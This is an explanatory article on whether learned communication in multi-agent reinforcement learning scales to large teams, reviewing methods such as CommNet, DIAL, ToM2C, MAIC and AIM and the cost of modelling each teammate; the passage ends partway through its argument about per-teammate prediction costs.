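# Can learned communication between agents scale to large populations, and why is modelling every other agent a bottleneck?

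## How agents learn to communicate, and which costs grow with the team

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent may be a robot, a car in a traffic simulation or a character in a video game. It observes part of the situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Messages can help when no agent sees enough to act well alone. In learned communication, the subject of a large body of work since 2016, agents learn through training what to send, when and to whom, rather than using messages written by a designer.

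Most work on learned communication has used small teams. Warehouses and road networks contain hundreds or thousands of machines, and a scheme that suits five agents may be impractical for five hundred. In the simplest scheme, every agent sends messages to every other, so the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the team size. Some schemes also require each agent to keep a teammate model (an explicit prediction of what one particular other agent sees, intends or will do) for every other agent. The question is whether learned communication can avoid this growth in messages and models and still be useful.

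### A warehouse as a decision problem

Researchers use a simulated warehouse as a standard test, in which robots carry shelves to workstations and then put them back. According to *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), each robot observes only a 3 × 3 patch of the floor and earns a reward only when it delivers a requested shelf. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists each robot's four actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, and load or unload. Robots can drive underneath the shelves when empty but have to keep to the corridors when loaded.

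Two loaded robots enter the same corridor from opposite ends, and neither sees the other until they are almost touching. If one had received a message about the other in time, it could have taken a different corridor.

The formal name for such a problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by the following ingredients, with the warehouse filled in here as the example:

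- I, the set of agents: the N robots.
- S, the set of states, with a probability distribution over starting states. One state fixes the position of every robot and shelf and the list of requested shelves.
- Aᵢ, the actions open to robot i. A joint action **a** contains one action for each robot.
- T(s, **a**, s′) = Pr(s′ | s, **a**), the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′.
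- R(s, **a**), a single reward for the whole team.
- Oᵢ, the observations robot i can receive: the possible contents of its 3 × 3 patch.
- O(**a**, s′, **o**) = Pr(**o** | **a**, s′), the probability that the robots together observe **o**.
- H, the number of steps, and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The problem is cooperative because the agents share a single reward. The warehouse simulator rewards each robot separately, so *Coordination Matters* (2026), an evaluation of cooperative methods, sums these rewards into one team reward.

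Each observation covers only nine squares, so a robot keeps a history hᵢ of its own past actions and observations. Its policy πᵢ maps that history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The goal is to find the set of policies, one per robot, that maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, **a**ₜ).

The problem is hard because control is decentralised. Robot 3's policy cannot use robot 7's history, yet the two policies must work together. Amato shows how large the search is by counting deterministic policies, of which each agent has |Aᵢ| raised to the power |Oᵢ|ᴴ. With four actions, two possible observations and three steps, that makes 4⁸ = 65,536 policies for one robot and 4⁸⁰, about 10⁴⁸, combinations for ten. In the worst case the problem is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the effort of solving it exactly grows doubly exponentially. A single decision-maker who sees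 the whole state can solve its problem in polynomial time.

Communication adds a second set of choices. In the version that Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026), in *SCoUT*, use, robot i decides at each step t whether to send (cᵢ = 1 or 0), picks a recipient ρᵢ, and transmits a message xᵢ, a list of d numbers. Robot j then finds in its mailbox, one step later,

mⱼ(t+1) = g({xᵢ(t) : cᵢ(t) = 1 and ρᵢ(t) = j}),

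where g condenses however many messages arrive into one list of fixed length. The robot acts on its history and its mailbox. The set of sender-to-recipient links in use at a given step is the communication graph. Other schemes let an agent address several recipients, or all of them.

Without a communication channel, each robot can act only on its own history. With a fast, free and perfect channel to every other robot, it can act on everything any robot has seen, and the team becomes in effect one controller operating all the robots. Other channels put the team between these extremes. Amato notes that such central control can outperform decentralised execution but scales worse, because the controller must choose among joint actions. With four actions per robot, there are about a million joint actions for ten robots and about 10⁶⁰ for a hundred. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2024) point out in *A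 survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication* that joint observations multiply in the same way.

### Training together, acting apart

The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of 29 publications, calls it the most common approach. Training typically takes place in a simulator, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The learning algorithm may use anything the simulator contains, such as the true state, the other robots' policies and an estimate of the value of the whole team's position. During execution, each robot runs its own policy on its own history.

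A common training method uses a centralised critic, a network that estimates from global information how much reward the team can expect. Engineers use these estimates to correct each robot's policy during training, then discard the critic before deployment. The robots therefore don't have to run the critic, but training still requires the computation to process everyone's information.

Amato traces centralized training for decentralized execution to planning research and, before that, to the team decision theory of the 1950s. He says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. This matters for communication because researchers use the term differently. In his account, agents need no communication once training ends. Researchers who study learned messages use the same term but let each agent act on any messages it receives as well as its own observations.

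### How CommNet and DIAL learned their messages

Learning to send useful messages by trial and error is hard because a message leads to a reward only if the receiver already knows how to use it. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example. One agent sees a random digit, 0 or 1, and may send one bit. A second agent then acts, and the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the digits and the action together. Until the second agent has learned to use the bit, the average reward is zero whichever bit the first agent sends. The sender therefore has no reason to prefer one message to another and never learns to send anything meaningful, so the receiver has nothing to learn from.

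Two papers in 2016 got around this by using gradients. A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers according to their gradients, which measure how much the final error would change if each number changed slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradients, working backwards from the network's output. If a message is a list of real numbers that enters the receiver's network, backpropagation can continue through the message into the sender's network. The gradients then show whether each number in the message should have been a little higher or lower, which gives the sender's network a direct correction.

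Foerster and colleagues built differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL, on this. In training, the receiver gets the sender's output m as a real number, with noise added and the result squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. In execution, the channel carries a single bit, which is 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise. The noise pushes the sender towards extreme values, so little is lost when the system rounds them to bits. They compared DIAL with a second system, RIAL, which treats the message as one more action and learns it from reward alone. One test was a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. With three agents, all versions solved it, and DIAL with network parameters shared across agents was fastest. With four agents, the largest team they tried, RIAL with a separate network per agent did no better than agents with no messages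 at all.

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, proposed CommNet, which does away with bits and addresses. All J agents run the same network. Agent j holds an internal state h, a list of numbers, and in each communication round i it computes

hⱼ(i+1) = f(hⱼ(i), cⱼ(i)), and then cⱼ(i+1) = (1 / (J − 1)) · Σ hₖ(i+1), summed over all agents k other than j.

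Before acting, each agent broadcasts its state and receives the average of the other agents' states, usually for two rounds. Because averaging is differentiable, gradients pass from every agent to every other. Dividing by J − 1, where J is the number of agents, keeps the input on the same scale when agents join or leave.

The main test was a simulated road junction with at most ten cars, each of which saw only the 3 × 3 squares around it. When the agents used a simple recurrent network, 19.5% of runs without communication ended in a collision, compared with 7.6% of runs with CommNet. On a harder map, with four connected junctions and up to 20 cars, the figures were 26.9% and 22.5%, each with a spread of about six points across repeated trainings, so the benefit there is hard to tell from noise. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of adding cars from the effect of changing the map.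 In another game, the researchers drew agents from a pool of 500, but only five played in any round.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues believed that CommNet would scale gracefully to large numbers of agents, perhaps with more sophisticated connections, but left this to future work. An earlier version of Zhu, Dastani and Wang's *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) noted that CommNet, DIAL and RIAL all connect every agent to every other, were tested on few agents, and left efficient communication as an open problem. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that most methods in this line of work assumed continuous messages, which take up limited bandwidth in real networks. DIAL's one-bit channel was an early exception.

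### Five costs behind one word

When someone asks whether such a scheme scales, they may mean any of five different things.

People usually measure communication cost by the number of messages sent. If each of N agents messages every other agent, the communication graph has N(N − 1) links. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared schemes under two smaller budgets, one link per agent and log₂ N links per agent, rounded up. For teams of 10, 100 and 1,000, the second budget is 4, 7 and 10 links per agent.

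| Links in use per step | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent to every other, N(N − 1) | 90 | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| About log₂ N links per agent | 40 | 700 | 10,000 |
| One link per agent | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Li and colleagues assume that every transmission adds the same communication load, and the table is based on the same assumption. But message length can matter as much as the number of messages. In the junction game, CommNet's agents exchanged lists of 50 numbers. At four bytes a number, a thousand agents connected all to all would send about 200 megabytes in each communication round of each step, while one-bit messages over the same links would need about 125 kilobytes.

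The number of messages each agent receives is separate from the total the team sends, because even a small total can all go to one agent. If every other robot in a warehouse of a thousand reports to the same foreman robot, the team sends only 999 messages, but the foreman has to take in all of them. Radio broadcasts widen the gap between messages sent and messages received, because a single transmission adds an incoming message for every agent in range.

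Computation per agent is the work a robot does to process its incoming messages and choose its actions. In CommNet, each agent averages the lists sent by the other N − 1 agents. A central unit could reduce this work by adding up all N lists once and sending back the total, so that each robot only has to subtract its own list and divide by N − 1. The central unit would then have to receive N messages. Schemes with attention, a learned calculation that scores each incoming message for relevance, have no such shortcut in general, and Wittner counts the pairwise scoring as a substantial overhead in both training and execution.

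Training takes memory, computing time and trial runs, all before any robot is deployed. CommNet took about 8.6 million simulated episodes per training run on its junction and combat games. Li and colleagues left out of their comparison every run that needed more than 40 gigabytes of memory on a graphics processor. Vora and colleagues trained CommFormer, a 2024 scheme that learns which pairs of agents should be connected, on a simulated battle between two teams of 100. After six days, about four times as long as they spent training their own method, it had completed roughly 35% of the planned training. They also suggest that larger teams may need more experience because, when many messages influence the same outcome, it is hard to tell which of them earned the reward. Training at full size is not always necessary, though, since Li and colleagues also trained policies in small teams and ran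 them in larger ones without further learning.

Delay is the time between an observation in one place and its use in another. It has two sources. The first is the channel itself. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, observe that most methods assume a message is available within the same decision step, whereas sensing, computing and transmission can make it arrive several steps late, when the corridor it describes may have emptied. They prove a limit on the reward a receiver loses this way:

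loss ≤ (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · E[Σₜ γᵗ √(Δₜ / 2)].

R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and Δₜ measures how far the stale message shifts the robot's action probabilities from those a fresh one would give (a Kullback–Leibler divergence). Team size does not appear in the bound. The bound is also loose. Two policies can never differ by more than 2R_max / (1 − γ) in total reward, so the bound is informative only while the expected sum stays below 1. With γ = 0.99 and a constant Δ, Δ must be below 0.0002.

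The second source of delay does grow with the team. In a sparse graph, a message reaches distant agents only if others pass it on. If each of N robots sends only to the next one in a ring, there is one link per agent, the fewest in the table, and a message takes N − 1 steps to reach the last robot. For 100 agents that is 99 steps, about half the length of the 200-step battles that Vora and colleagues simulated. Li and colleagues show that a better choice of links cuts this to about log₂ N steps, still with one link per agent.

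### What "bounded" means

Let cᵢ(N) be what agent i must send, receive or compute in one step in a team of N agents. This cost is bounded if there is a constant C such that cᵢ(N) ≤ C for every agent i and every team size N. The team's total cost is then at most C · N, so it grows at most in proportion to the team's size. Communication must be measured in bits, or messages must have a fixed maximum length, because otherwise agents could meet the bound by putting more data into each message as the team grows.

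A total that grows no faster than the team does not guarantee a fixed limit on each agent's load. In the foreman example, the total is below N, but one agent's inbox grows without limit. A load of log₂ N also has no fixed limit, though it reaches only about 20 in a team of a million, and an engineer may reasonably not care. The matching condition for delay is a fixed limit on the number of steps a message takes to arrive, and for training it is a fixed limit on memory and experience per agent.

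A scheme can keep one cost bounded as the team grows but not another. In the method of Vora and colleagues, each agent writes to at most one recipient per step, so the number of messages it sends is bounded. The number it receives can still grow with the team, because all the other agents can choose the same recipient, even though the average inbox holds at most one message. Strictly speaking, computation also grows, because an agent must score all N candidates before it sends.

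When every robot needs information from the whole team, a fixed cap on the messages each robot receives per step makes delay grow with team size. Suppose each of N robots can receive at most k messages per step and holds one fact that everyone needs. After one step a robot can know at most k + 1 facts, counting its own, and after d steps at most (k + 1)ᵈ. For every robot to know all N facts, (k + 1)ᵈ must be at least N, so d must be at least log N / log(k + 1). For k = 1, that means at least 4, 7 and 10 steps for teams of 10, 100 and 1,000. This limit does not apply where robots need to hear only from their neighbours.

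### How large the tested teams are

Vora and colleagues say that researchers typically demonstrate learned communication with roughly 10 to 100 agents. A year earlier, Li and colleagues judged that most existing strategies suit small teams and may struggle with dozens or hundreds of agents; their own experiments used 20 to 100. The warehouse experiments are at the low end, since *Coordination Matters* still used the standard versions with two and four robots. Vora and colleagues describe their method as working with hundreds of agents, but the 200 agents in their largest battle form two opposing teams, so the team size that matters for communication is 100. In June 2026, *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning for large agent teams and long-horizon tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026) still listed the number of agents as a critical consideration for applying these methods to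 complex problems.

One result lies above the range. Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, trained simulated robots to cross a shared grid without collisions, and tested them in teams of up to 256. The robots communicate in four rounds per step. In each round, a robot takes in at most 13 messages, including its own, from robots within five squares. It can send to at most 120 others, because there are only 120 other squares within that radius and each holds at most one robot. Training took about 900 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

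This work differs from the rest of the field in its training and its task. The robots learned by imitating about 750 million examples of a central planner's moves, without team reward, and learned their messages through gradients, much as in CommNet. The task suits short-range communication because a robot avoids collisions mostly by knowing about the robots next to it. Vyaltsev and colleagues report that their scheme scales linearly with the number of robots, as one would expect when there is a fixed limit on the messages each robot receives. Linear scaling does not by itself show that a team of thousands would coordinate as well as one of 256.

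## What it means to model a teammate, and how communication uses the model

A CommNet agent acts on the average of what its teammates broadcast, without predicting what any one of them will do. In several later schemes, each agent also makes such predictions and uses them to decide whom to message and what to send. In one recent scheme, agents use only the predictions and send no messages.

### What counts as a teammate model

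Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function. Its input is some part of the interaction so far, and its output is a prediction of some property of that agent, such as its next action, its goal or its general style of play. Within a team, agent i's model of teammate j is

ŷᵢⱼ = f(hᵢ, j),

where hᵢ is agent i's own history and ŷᵢⱼ is the prediction. The prediction concerns one particular agent, and it can be wrong. Anyone who knew what agent j saw, wanted or did could check it.

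*Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models* (Czechowski and Oliehoek, 2020) gives an example with cleaning robots. Before each move, a robot runs thousands of possible futures through a simulator of the factory floor and picks the action that does best on average. The simulator needs an action from every robot, so the planning robot has to guess what the others will do. At first, it guessed using hand-written rules. On a small map with two robots and eight pieces of litter, these rules led each robot to expect the other to clear the piles of two. Both headed for the single pieces, and together they cleaned about 5.5 pieces on average. The researchers then trained a neural network on records of what each robot had done in each situation, and one robot used it to predict the other's actions in its simulator. The average rose to about 7.9, without the robots exchanging any messages. Only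 one robot at a time adopted new models, because two robots that adapt to each other at once can keep making wrong assumptions about each other indefinitely.

Teammate models can reduce computation as well as add to it. In a team of four robots with five actions each, a robot with models searches over its own five actions instead of the 625 joint actions it could otherwise search. It uses the models to predict its teammates' actions, which takes one prediction per teammate for every simulated step. Czechowski and Oliehoek's robots simulated 20,000 futures of up to ten steps before each move, or up to 200,000 predictions per teammate.

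An attention weight is not a teammate model, although an agent may compute one per teammate. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, agent i combines its incoming messages mⱼ as

cᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ mⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = softmax(uᵢᵀ W uⱼ).

Here uᵢ and uⱼ are learned lists of numbers that describe the two agents, W is a learned matrix, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A weight of 0.3 sets how much agent j's message influences agent i, but it isn't a prediction about agent j that could turn out to be wrong. The calculation also needs uⱼ and the message from agent j, whereas a teammate model works from agent i's own history.

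Running the same network, as CommNet's agents do, is also not enough to give agents models of their teammates. Agent i could in principle predict agent j by running the shared network on agent j's observation, but it doesn't have that observation, and no step of CommNet performs the calculation. Sharing a network reduces the number of parameters to train and store, but not the number of predictions. Two of the schemes below share one set of parameters and still compute a separate prediction for each teammate.

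A centralised critic comes closer to modelling teammates because its input covers every agent. But it estimates future reward rather than predicting anything about a teammate, and the agents never run it when they act.

The boundary is less clear for agents that learn from reward alone. Such an agent's network may encode some expectation about its teammates without ever outputting it. Albrecht and Stone treat this implicit modelling separately from the explicit kind. Below, "teammate model" means an explicit model, for which we can count the resources used per teammate.

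### How ToM2C infers a teammate's goals

*ToM2C* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) combines teammate models with learned messages. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. In one of the paper's two tasks, a team of sensors that can turn like security cameras tries to keep moving targets in view. A sensor's goals are the targets it chooses to follow. The team wastes a sensor if two of them follow the same target while another target goes unwatched.

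At each step, sensor i first uses a small network to estimate teammate j's observation from j's pose, meaning where j stands and which way it faces. Every sensor has access to the poses of all the others. The network learns by predicting which targets lie in j's field of view.

Sensor i then combines the estimate with its own view of the targets to infer j's goals. The result is a probability ĝᵢⱼ(q), for each target q, that j will follow it. With five targets, these inferred goals are five numbers. During training, the simulator records what j really chose: gⱼ(q) is 1 if j followed target q and 0 if it did not. The goal-inference loss compares the two, and training makes it as small as possible:

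L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Σ_q [ gⱼ(q) log ĝᵢⱼ(q) + (1 − gⱼ(q)) log(1 − ĝᵢⱼ(q)) ].

If j did follow the target, predicting 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and predicting 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

Next, sensor i decides whether to message j. It builds its own local graph of the team, in which each node is an agent, described by sensor i's inferences about that agent. A graph neural network passes information along the graph's links, then outputs a yes-or-no decision to send for each of sensor i's outgoing links.

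When the decision is yes, the message to j consists of ĝᵢⱼ, the goals that sensor i has inferred for j. Sensor i plans on the assumption that j will cover those targets, so j learns from the message which targets i is leaving to it. Sensor i then picks its own targets based on what it sees, what it has inferred about the others and the messages it has received. A separate low-level controller turns the sensor towards them.

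### Which messages ToM2C cuts

Wang and colleagues reduce traffic by asking whether a message makes any difference to the agent that receives it. Let p be the receiver's probabilities over its choices when it has all its messages, and let p₋ⱼ be its probabilities when the message from agent j is missing. If

D_KL(p ‖ p₋ⱼ) < δ,

the link from j is redundant. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart, and δ is a threshold that the designer sets. Suppose a receiver chooses between two targets. If a message moves its probabilities from 68:32 to 70:30, the divergence is about 0.001, and the message was hardly worth sending. If the message moves them from 50:50 to 90:10, the divergence is about 0.37.

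A sender cannot run this test while acting, because it would need the receiver's observation and the receiver's other messages. Training therefore uses the test to label each link as one to keep or cut, and a second loss trains the sender's yes-or-no decision to match the labels. During execution, the sender relies only on its local graph.

The rule has a weakness because it removes one message at a time. If two teammates send the same warning, removing either one leaves the receiver's decision unchanged, so the rule can mark both links for cutting. The receiver would then get no warning.

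### The work ToM2C does at each step

In a team of n agents, each agent evaluates one model per teammate at every step, which makes n − 1 evaluations per agent and n(n − 1) for the whole team. Storage does not grow with the team because the models share parameters.

The local graph adds more computation. Its equations update every pair of agents, although the appendix never describes the graph as complete. With n agents, that makes n(n − 1) directed links in each agent's graph. Every agent builds its own graph, so the team computes n²(n − 1) links in total, which grows with the cube of the team size.

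| Calculations per step in ToM2C | n = 7 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate models, one agent | 6 | 99 | 999 |
| Teammate models, whole team | 42 | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| Local-graph links, one agent | 42 | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| Local-graph links, whole team | 294 | 990,000 | 999,000,000 |

The agents do this work in parallel, each on its own processor, so the time per step depends on the rows for one agent. The values in those rows also grow with n, the second with its square. For seven agents, neither matters much, because 42 passes through a small network are a trivial load for a modern processor.

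In return, the team puts less load on its communication channel. An agent could learn its teammates' goals by having them all report, but it would then receive n − 1 messages. A ToM2C agent infers most of this itself and sends messages only where it expects them to change a decision. This is a sensible trade where radio capacity is scarce and processors are cheap, because each robot brings its own processor but all of them share the channel.

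ToM2C reduces communication by less than a count of messages suggests, because it also relies on every agent's pose. If the agents can see one another, or an overhead camera tracks them all, the poses may be easy to obtain. In the warehouse, where each robot sees only a 3 × 3 area, the robots would have to transmit their poses, and each would need n − 1 of them at every step. ToM2C doesn't account for this traffic when it decides which agents should communicate.

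### How well ToM2C works with up to ten agents

Wang and colleagues trained their sensor team with four sensors and five targets, then tested it without further training on all 81 combinations of 2 to 10 sensors and 2 to 10 targets. They concluded that it generalised well across scales. This was possible partly because its models take a teammate's pose as input rather than an ID. *Scalable Communication for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects to methods that model each teammate by ID, since a network trained on a fixed set of IDs is no use when the team changes size.

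The test covers a modest range, however. A sensor evaluates at most nine models, compared with three in training. Settings with many sensors and few targets are also inherently easy, because several sensors can make the same choice without much harm.

The other task was cooperative navigation, in which agents must spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. Rewards are negative, so scores closer to zero are better. With seven agents, ToM2C, in which each agent makes its own decisions, scored −0.79. TarMAC, in which agents weigh incoming messages by attention, scored −2.14. HiT-MAC, in which a central coordinator assigns targets to the agents, did best with −0.61. ToM2C thus closed almost nine tenths of the gap between TarMAC and HiT-MAC.

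These scores measure the whole system. The teammate models themselves were right 98.1% of the time about what a teammate could see and 80.2% of the time about its goals. The first figure is unsurprising, since field of view is mostly geometry once an agent knows the poses. How good 80.2% is depends on how many targets each sensor follows. If every sensor followed one target out of five, a model that always predicted "no" would be right for about 80% of sensor–target pairs. Still, the agents coordinated well without perfect models, and messages gave them a chance to correct some errors.

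### MAIC: messages that change a teammate's preferences

ToM2C's messages give the receiver information to use as it likes, whereas messages in MAIC (multi-agent incentive communication) act directly on the receiver's choice. Yuan, Wang and colleagues presented MAIC at the AAAI conference in 2022 in *Multi-Agent Incentive Communication via Decentralized Teammate Modeling*.

Each MAIC agent keeps a score, called a Q-value, for every action open to it, and normally takes the action with the highest score. The message from agent i to agent j is a list with one number per action, which agent j adds to its own scores:

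Qⱼ(a) = Qⱼ,local(a) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ mᵢⱼ(a).

Suppose a robot scores "forward" at 0.5 and "turn left" at 0.4. A teammate that can see a blockage ahead sends 0.3 for "turn left", which raises that score to 0.7, so the robot turns. Yuan and colleagues prefer sending score adjustments to sending observations because the receiver's policy does not have to learn how to interpret an extra input. The message length depends on the number of actions and does not grow with the team.

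To tailor a message to a teammate, an agent needs some model of that teammate. Agent i feeds its own history τᵢ and teammate j's identity number dⱼ into an encoder, which returns the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution. The agent then draws a list of numbers zᵢⱼ from that distribution to represent j. From zᵢⱼ and its own history, it computes the content of the message, vᵢⱼ, and a weight αᵢⱼ for how much j matters to it. The weights over all teammates add up to 1, and agent i sends j the message mᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ.

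This is a looser kind of teammate model than ToM2C's, because nobody can read a prediction off zᵢⱼ and check it. Yuan and colleagues want zᵢⱼ to carry information about the action aⱼ that the teammate takes. Their training loss compares two distributions over z, one that the encoder computes without knowing aⱼ and one that a second network computes with it:

L = Σᵢ≠ⱼ E[ D_KL( p(z | τᵢ, dⱼ) ‖ q(z | τᵢ, aⱼ, dⱼ) ) ].

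They derive this from a lower bound on the mutual information between zᵢⱼ and aⱼ, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The bound is weak because the loss enters it with a minus sign, so it can never rise above zero, and mutual information is never negative anyway. Two networks that ignored their inputs and always returned the same Gaussian would bring the loss to zero, even though zᵢⱼ would reveal nothing about aⱼ. So if the models are informative, it must be because of the team's reward.

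The experiments give some evidence that it did. The main tests used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battle scenarios in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Across 13 maps, MAIC ended training with an average win rate nearly 20 points above the other methods and had the best result on up to 10 maps. On two hard maps, the researchers also tested a version without teammate models, whose agents broadcast the same message to everybody. It did about as well as QMIX, a widely used method without messages. A version that kept the models but weighted all teammates equally did better than both, though not as well as full MAIC. QMIX still did worse than MAIC when given as many parameters. Tailored messages clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't establish whether this was because the models predicted teammates' actions or simply because each teammate got its own message.

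In a foraging game with four agents, those that could often see one another produced similar representations of each teammate. Their representations of agent 1, which was out of their sight for a few steps, varied much more, and agent 1, far from the others, distributed its weights somewhat arbitrarily. This suggests that models relying on local observation work worst for distant teammates, about whom a message might reveal the most. In a game called Hallway, three agents must reach the same spot at the same moment and each sees only its own position, so agent i has no way to infer where j is. MAIC learned to solve this game, while QMIX and two other communication methods almost always failed. MAIC's success must have come from the sender's knowledge of its own position, since the sender had no observations of its teammates from which to model them.

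MAIC also learns to limit communication. An extra loss pushes each agent to concentrate its weights on a few teammates, and agent i can cut its link to teammate j when the weight αᵢⱼ is below δ/n, where δ is between 0 and 1. If an agent spread its weights evenly, each would be 1/(n − 1), which is always above δ/n, and no link would be cut. The amount of communication saved therefore depends on how far training has concentrated the weights.

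On one map, MAIC had concentrated its communication in a small share of its messages. Yuan and colleagues took trained teams and removed a growing share of their messages, smallest values first. MAIC won 96.7% of its battles with every message in place and 96.5% with 90% of them removed. An earlier scheme called NDQ, whose agents use messages as additional input, dropped from 72.5% to 7.5% in the same test. The map has ten friendly units and therefore 90 links, so removing 90% left about nine, or roughly one per agent.

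But an agent must model every teammate to compute the weights that show which of its messages are unimportant. Each of the ten agents therefore still evaluated nine models per step. On the largest map that Yuan and colleagues name, with 27 friendly units, each agent would evaluate 26 models per step and the team 702, however many links the agents cut. The researchers acknowledge that the method may be intractable with hundreds or thousands of agents and suggest grouping them.

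### AIM: modelling in place of messages

If models make most messages unnecessary, an agent may be able to do without messages entirely. *Think How Your Teammates Think* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with a method called AIM. The paper points out that real channels suffer from noise, delay and attacks, and that an agent avoids all three if it infers what its teammates are doing. The name refers to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism perceives its surroundings, forms beliefs and acts on them. An AIM agent estimates each teammate's perceptions, beliefs and actions, and the paper calls these estimates portraits.

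For the perception portrait, agent i recalculates the positions in its own observation relative to teammate j and keeps only the part that j could also see. A recurrent network summarises how this overlap changes over time. The belief portrait is a vector much like MAIC's zᵢⱼ, which agent i samples from a Gaussian that depends on its own history and j's index. Training uses the same mutual-information loss, plus a second loss that keeps the vector from changing abruptly between steps. The action portrait is a prediction of j's action, which another network computes from the other two portraits.

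In training, a cross-entropy loss compares this predicted action with the one teammate j took. This fixes the weakness in MAIC's loss, because a belief portrait that revealed nothing about j would now make the action prediction worse and raise the loss. Performance fell significantly when Wu and colleagues removed either the action portrait or the belief portrait.

AIM then selects among teammates by using a small network to score the accuracy of each perception portrait. It trains these scores with two losses, neither of which measures accuracy directly. The first makes agent i's score for j match j's score for i, because both portraits describe the same overlap between their views. The second raises the score an agent gives its own, real observation, on the expectation that portraits resembling a real observation will then score well too. Agent i keeps the k teammates with the highest scores,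 applies attention to them, and adds the weighted average of their belief portraits to its own history before choosing an action. Increasing k helped up to a point, after which adding teammates made the agents' decisions worse.

On three StarCraft maps with six to eight friendly units, AIM outperformed both MAIC and T2MAC, a later communication method. On two of these maps, AIM won 58.7% and 67.6% of battles, while QMIX won none. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the units being close together, which means messages add little to what each unit can already see. AIM also matched or beat the communication methods on a newer version of the benchmark, in which units start far apart.

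The approach is limited because a perception portrait contains only what agent i has observed. It can help i anticipate how j will react to things they both see, but it cannot supply anything that only j sees. The two loaded robots in the warehouse corridor could not form portraits of each other until they almost touched, but they could warn each other in time by sending messages. In close-quarters battles, such cases may be rare enough that agents do nearly as well without messages.

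AIM also needs every agent's true actions during training, a requirement that *MetaMind* (2026) is designed to avoid. Its agent learns from its own experience how goals lead to behaviour, then reverses this reasoning to infer teammates' goals and beliefs from how they move. When all methods had limited training on StarCraft maps, MetaMind's win rate was 54% higher than that of earlier decentralised methods that learn a predictive model of their environment.

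An AIM agent sends no messages, but it still has to model every teammate. It builds a portrait of each one, scores the portraits, and keeps only k of them. In a team of 1,000, an agent that keeps five portraits would still build 999 at each step. Wu and colleagues fix k and leave a selection that adapts to the situation for future work. That would change how many portraits an agent uses but not how many it builds.

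## Why modelling every teammate becomes a bottleneck

The argument that schemes such as ToM2C, MAIC and AIM cannot cope with large teams has five premises:

1. An agent that models all its teammates must make N − 1 predictions at every step.
2. Each prediction needs information about its subject, and a local view contains none about distant teammates.
3. Every prediction can be wrong, and the chance that all of them are right falls as the team grows.
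4. Teammates also model one another, so an agent that wants to predict them must model their models.
5. Teammates keep learning during training, so models of them go out of date.

If these premises all hold, modelling every teammate becomes unworkable beyond some team size. But a premise may describe either a need for more computation, which a faster processor or a longer training run can meet, or a limit that no amount of computing removes.

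### Premise 1: one prediction per teammate, at every step

A teammate model f(hᵢ, j) gives a prediction about one agent j, so an agent must evaluate it N − 1 times to get predictions about all its teammates.

Similar agents can share a network, as in *ToM2C*, but each agent still runs it once for every teammate. Without sharing, storage grows too. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), each agent learns with the help of private models of how the others act and gossip. In one version, it fits a separate pair of networks for every opponent, so a hundred agents would need 9,900 pairs in total.

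An agent can also model the whole team in a single evaluation. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) describes POAM, a method for agents that meet new teammates in every episode. A recurrent network condenses the agent's own history into one list of numbers, and a second network uses that list to predict what every teammate observes and does. The agent therefore processes its history only once, however many teammates it has. The second network still has to produce an output for each teammate, but one more output takes far less computation than another run of the whole network. However, if the list's length stays fixed while the team grows, it has less room for whatever distinguishes one teammate from another.

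If the networks are small, an agent can run all N − 1 evaluations in time. Suppose one prediction takes 10,000 multiplications. In a team of 1,000, an agent that acts ten times a second would need about 100 million multiplications a second, and an ordinary processor performs billions.

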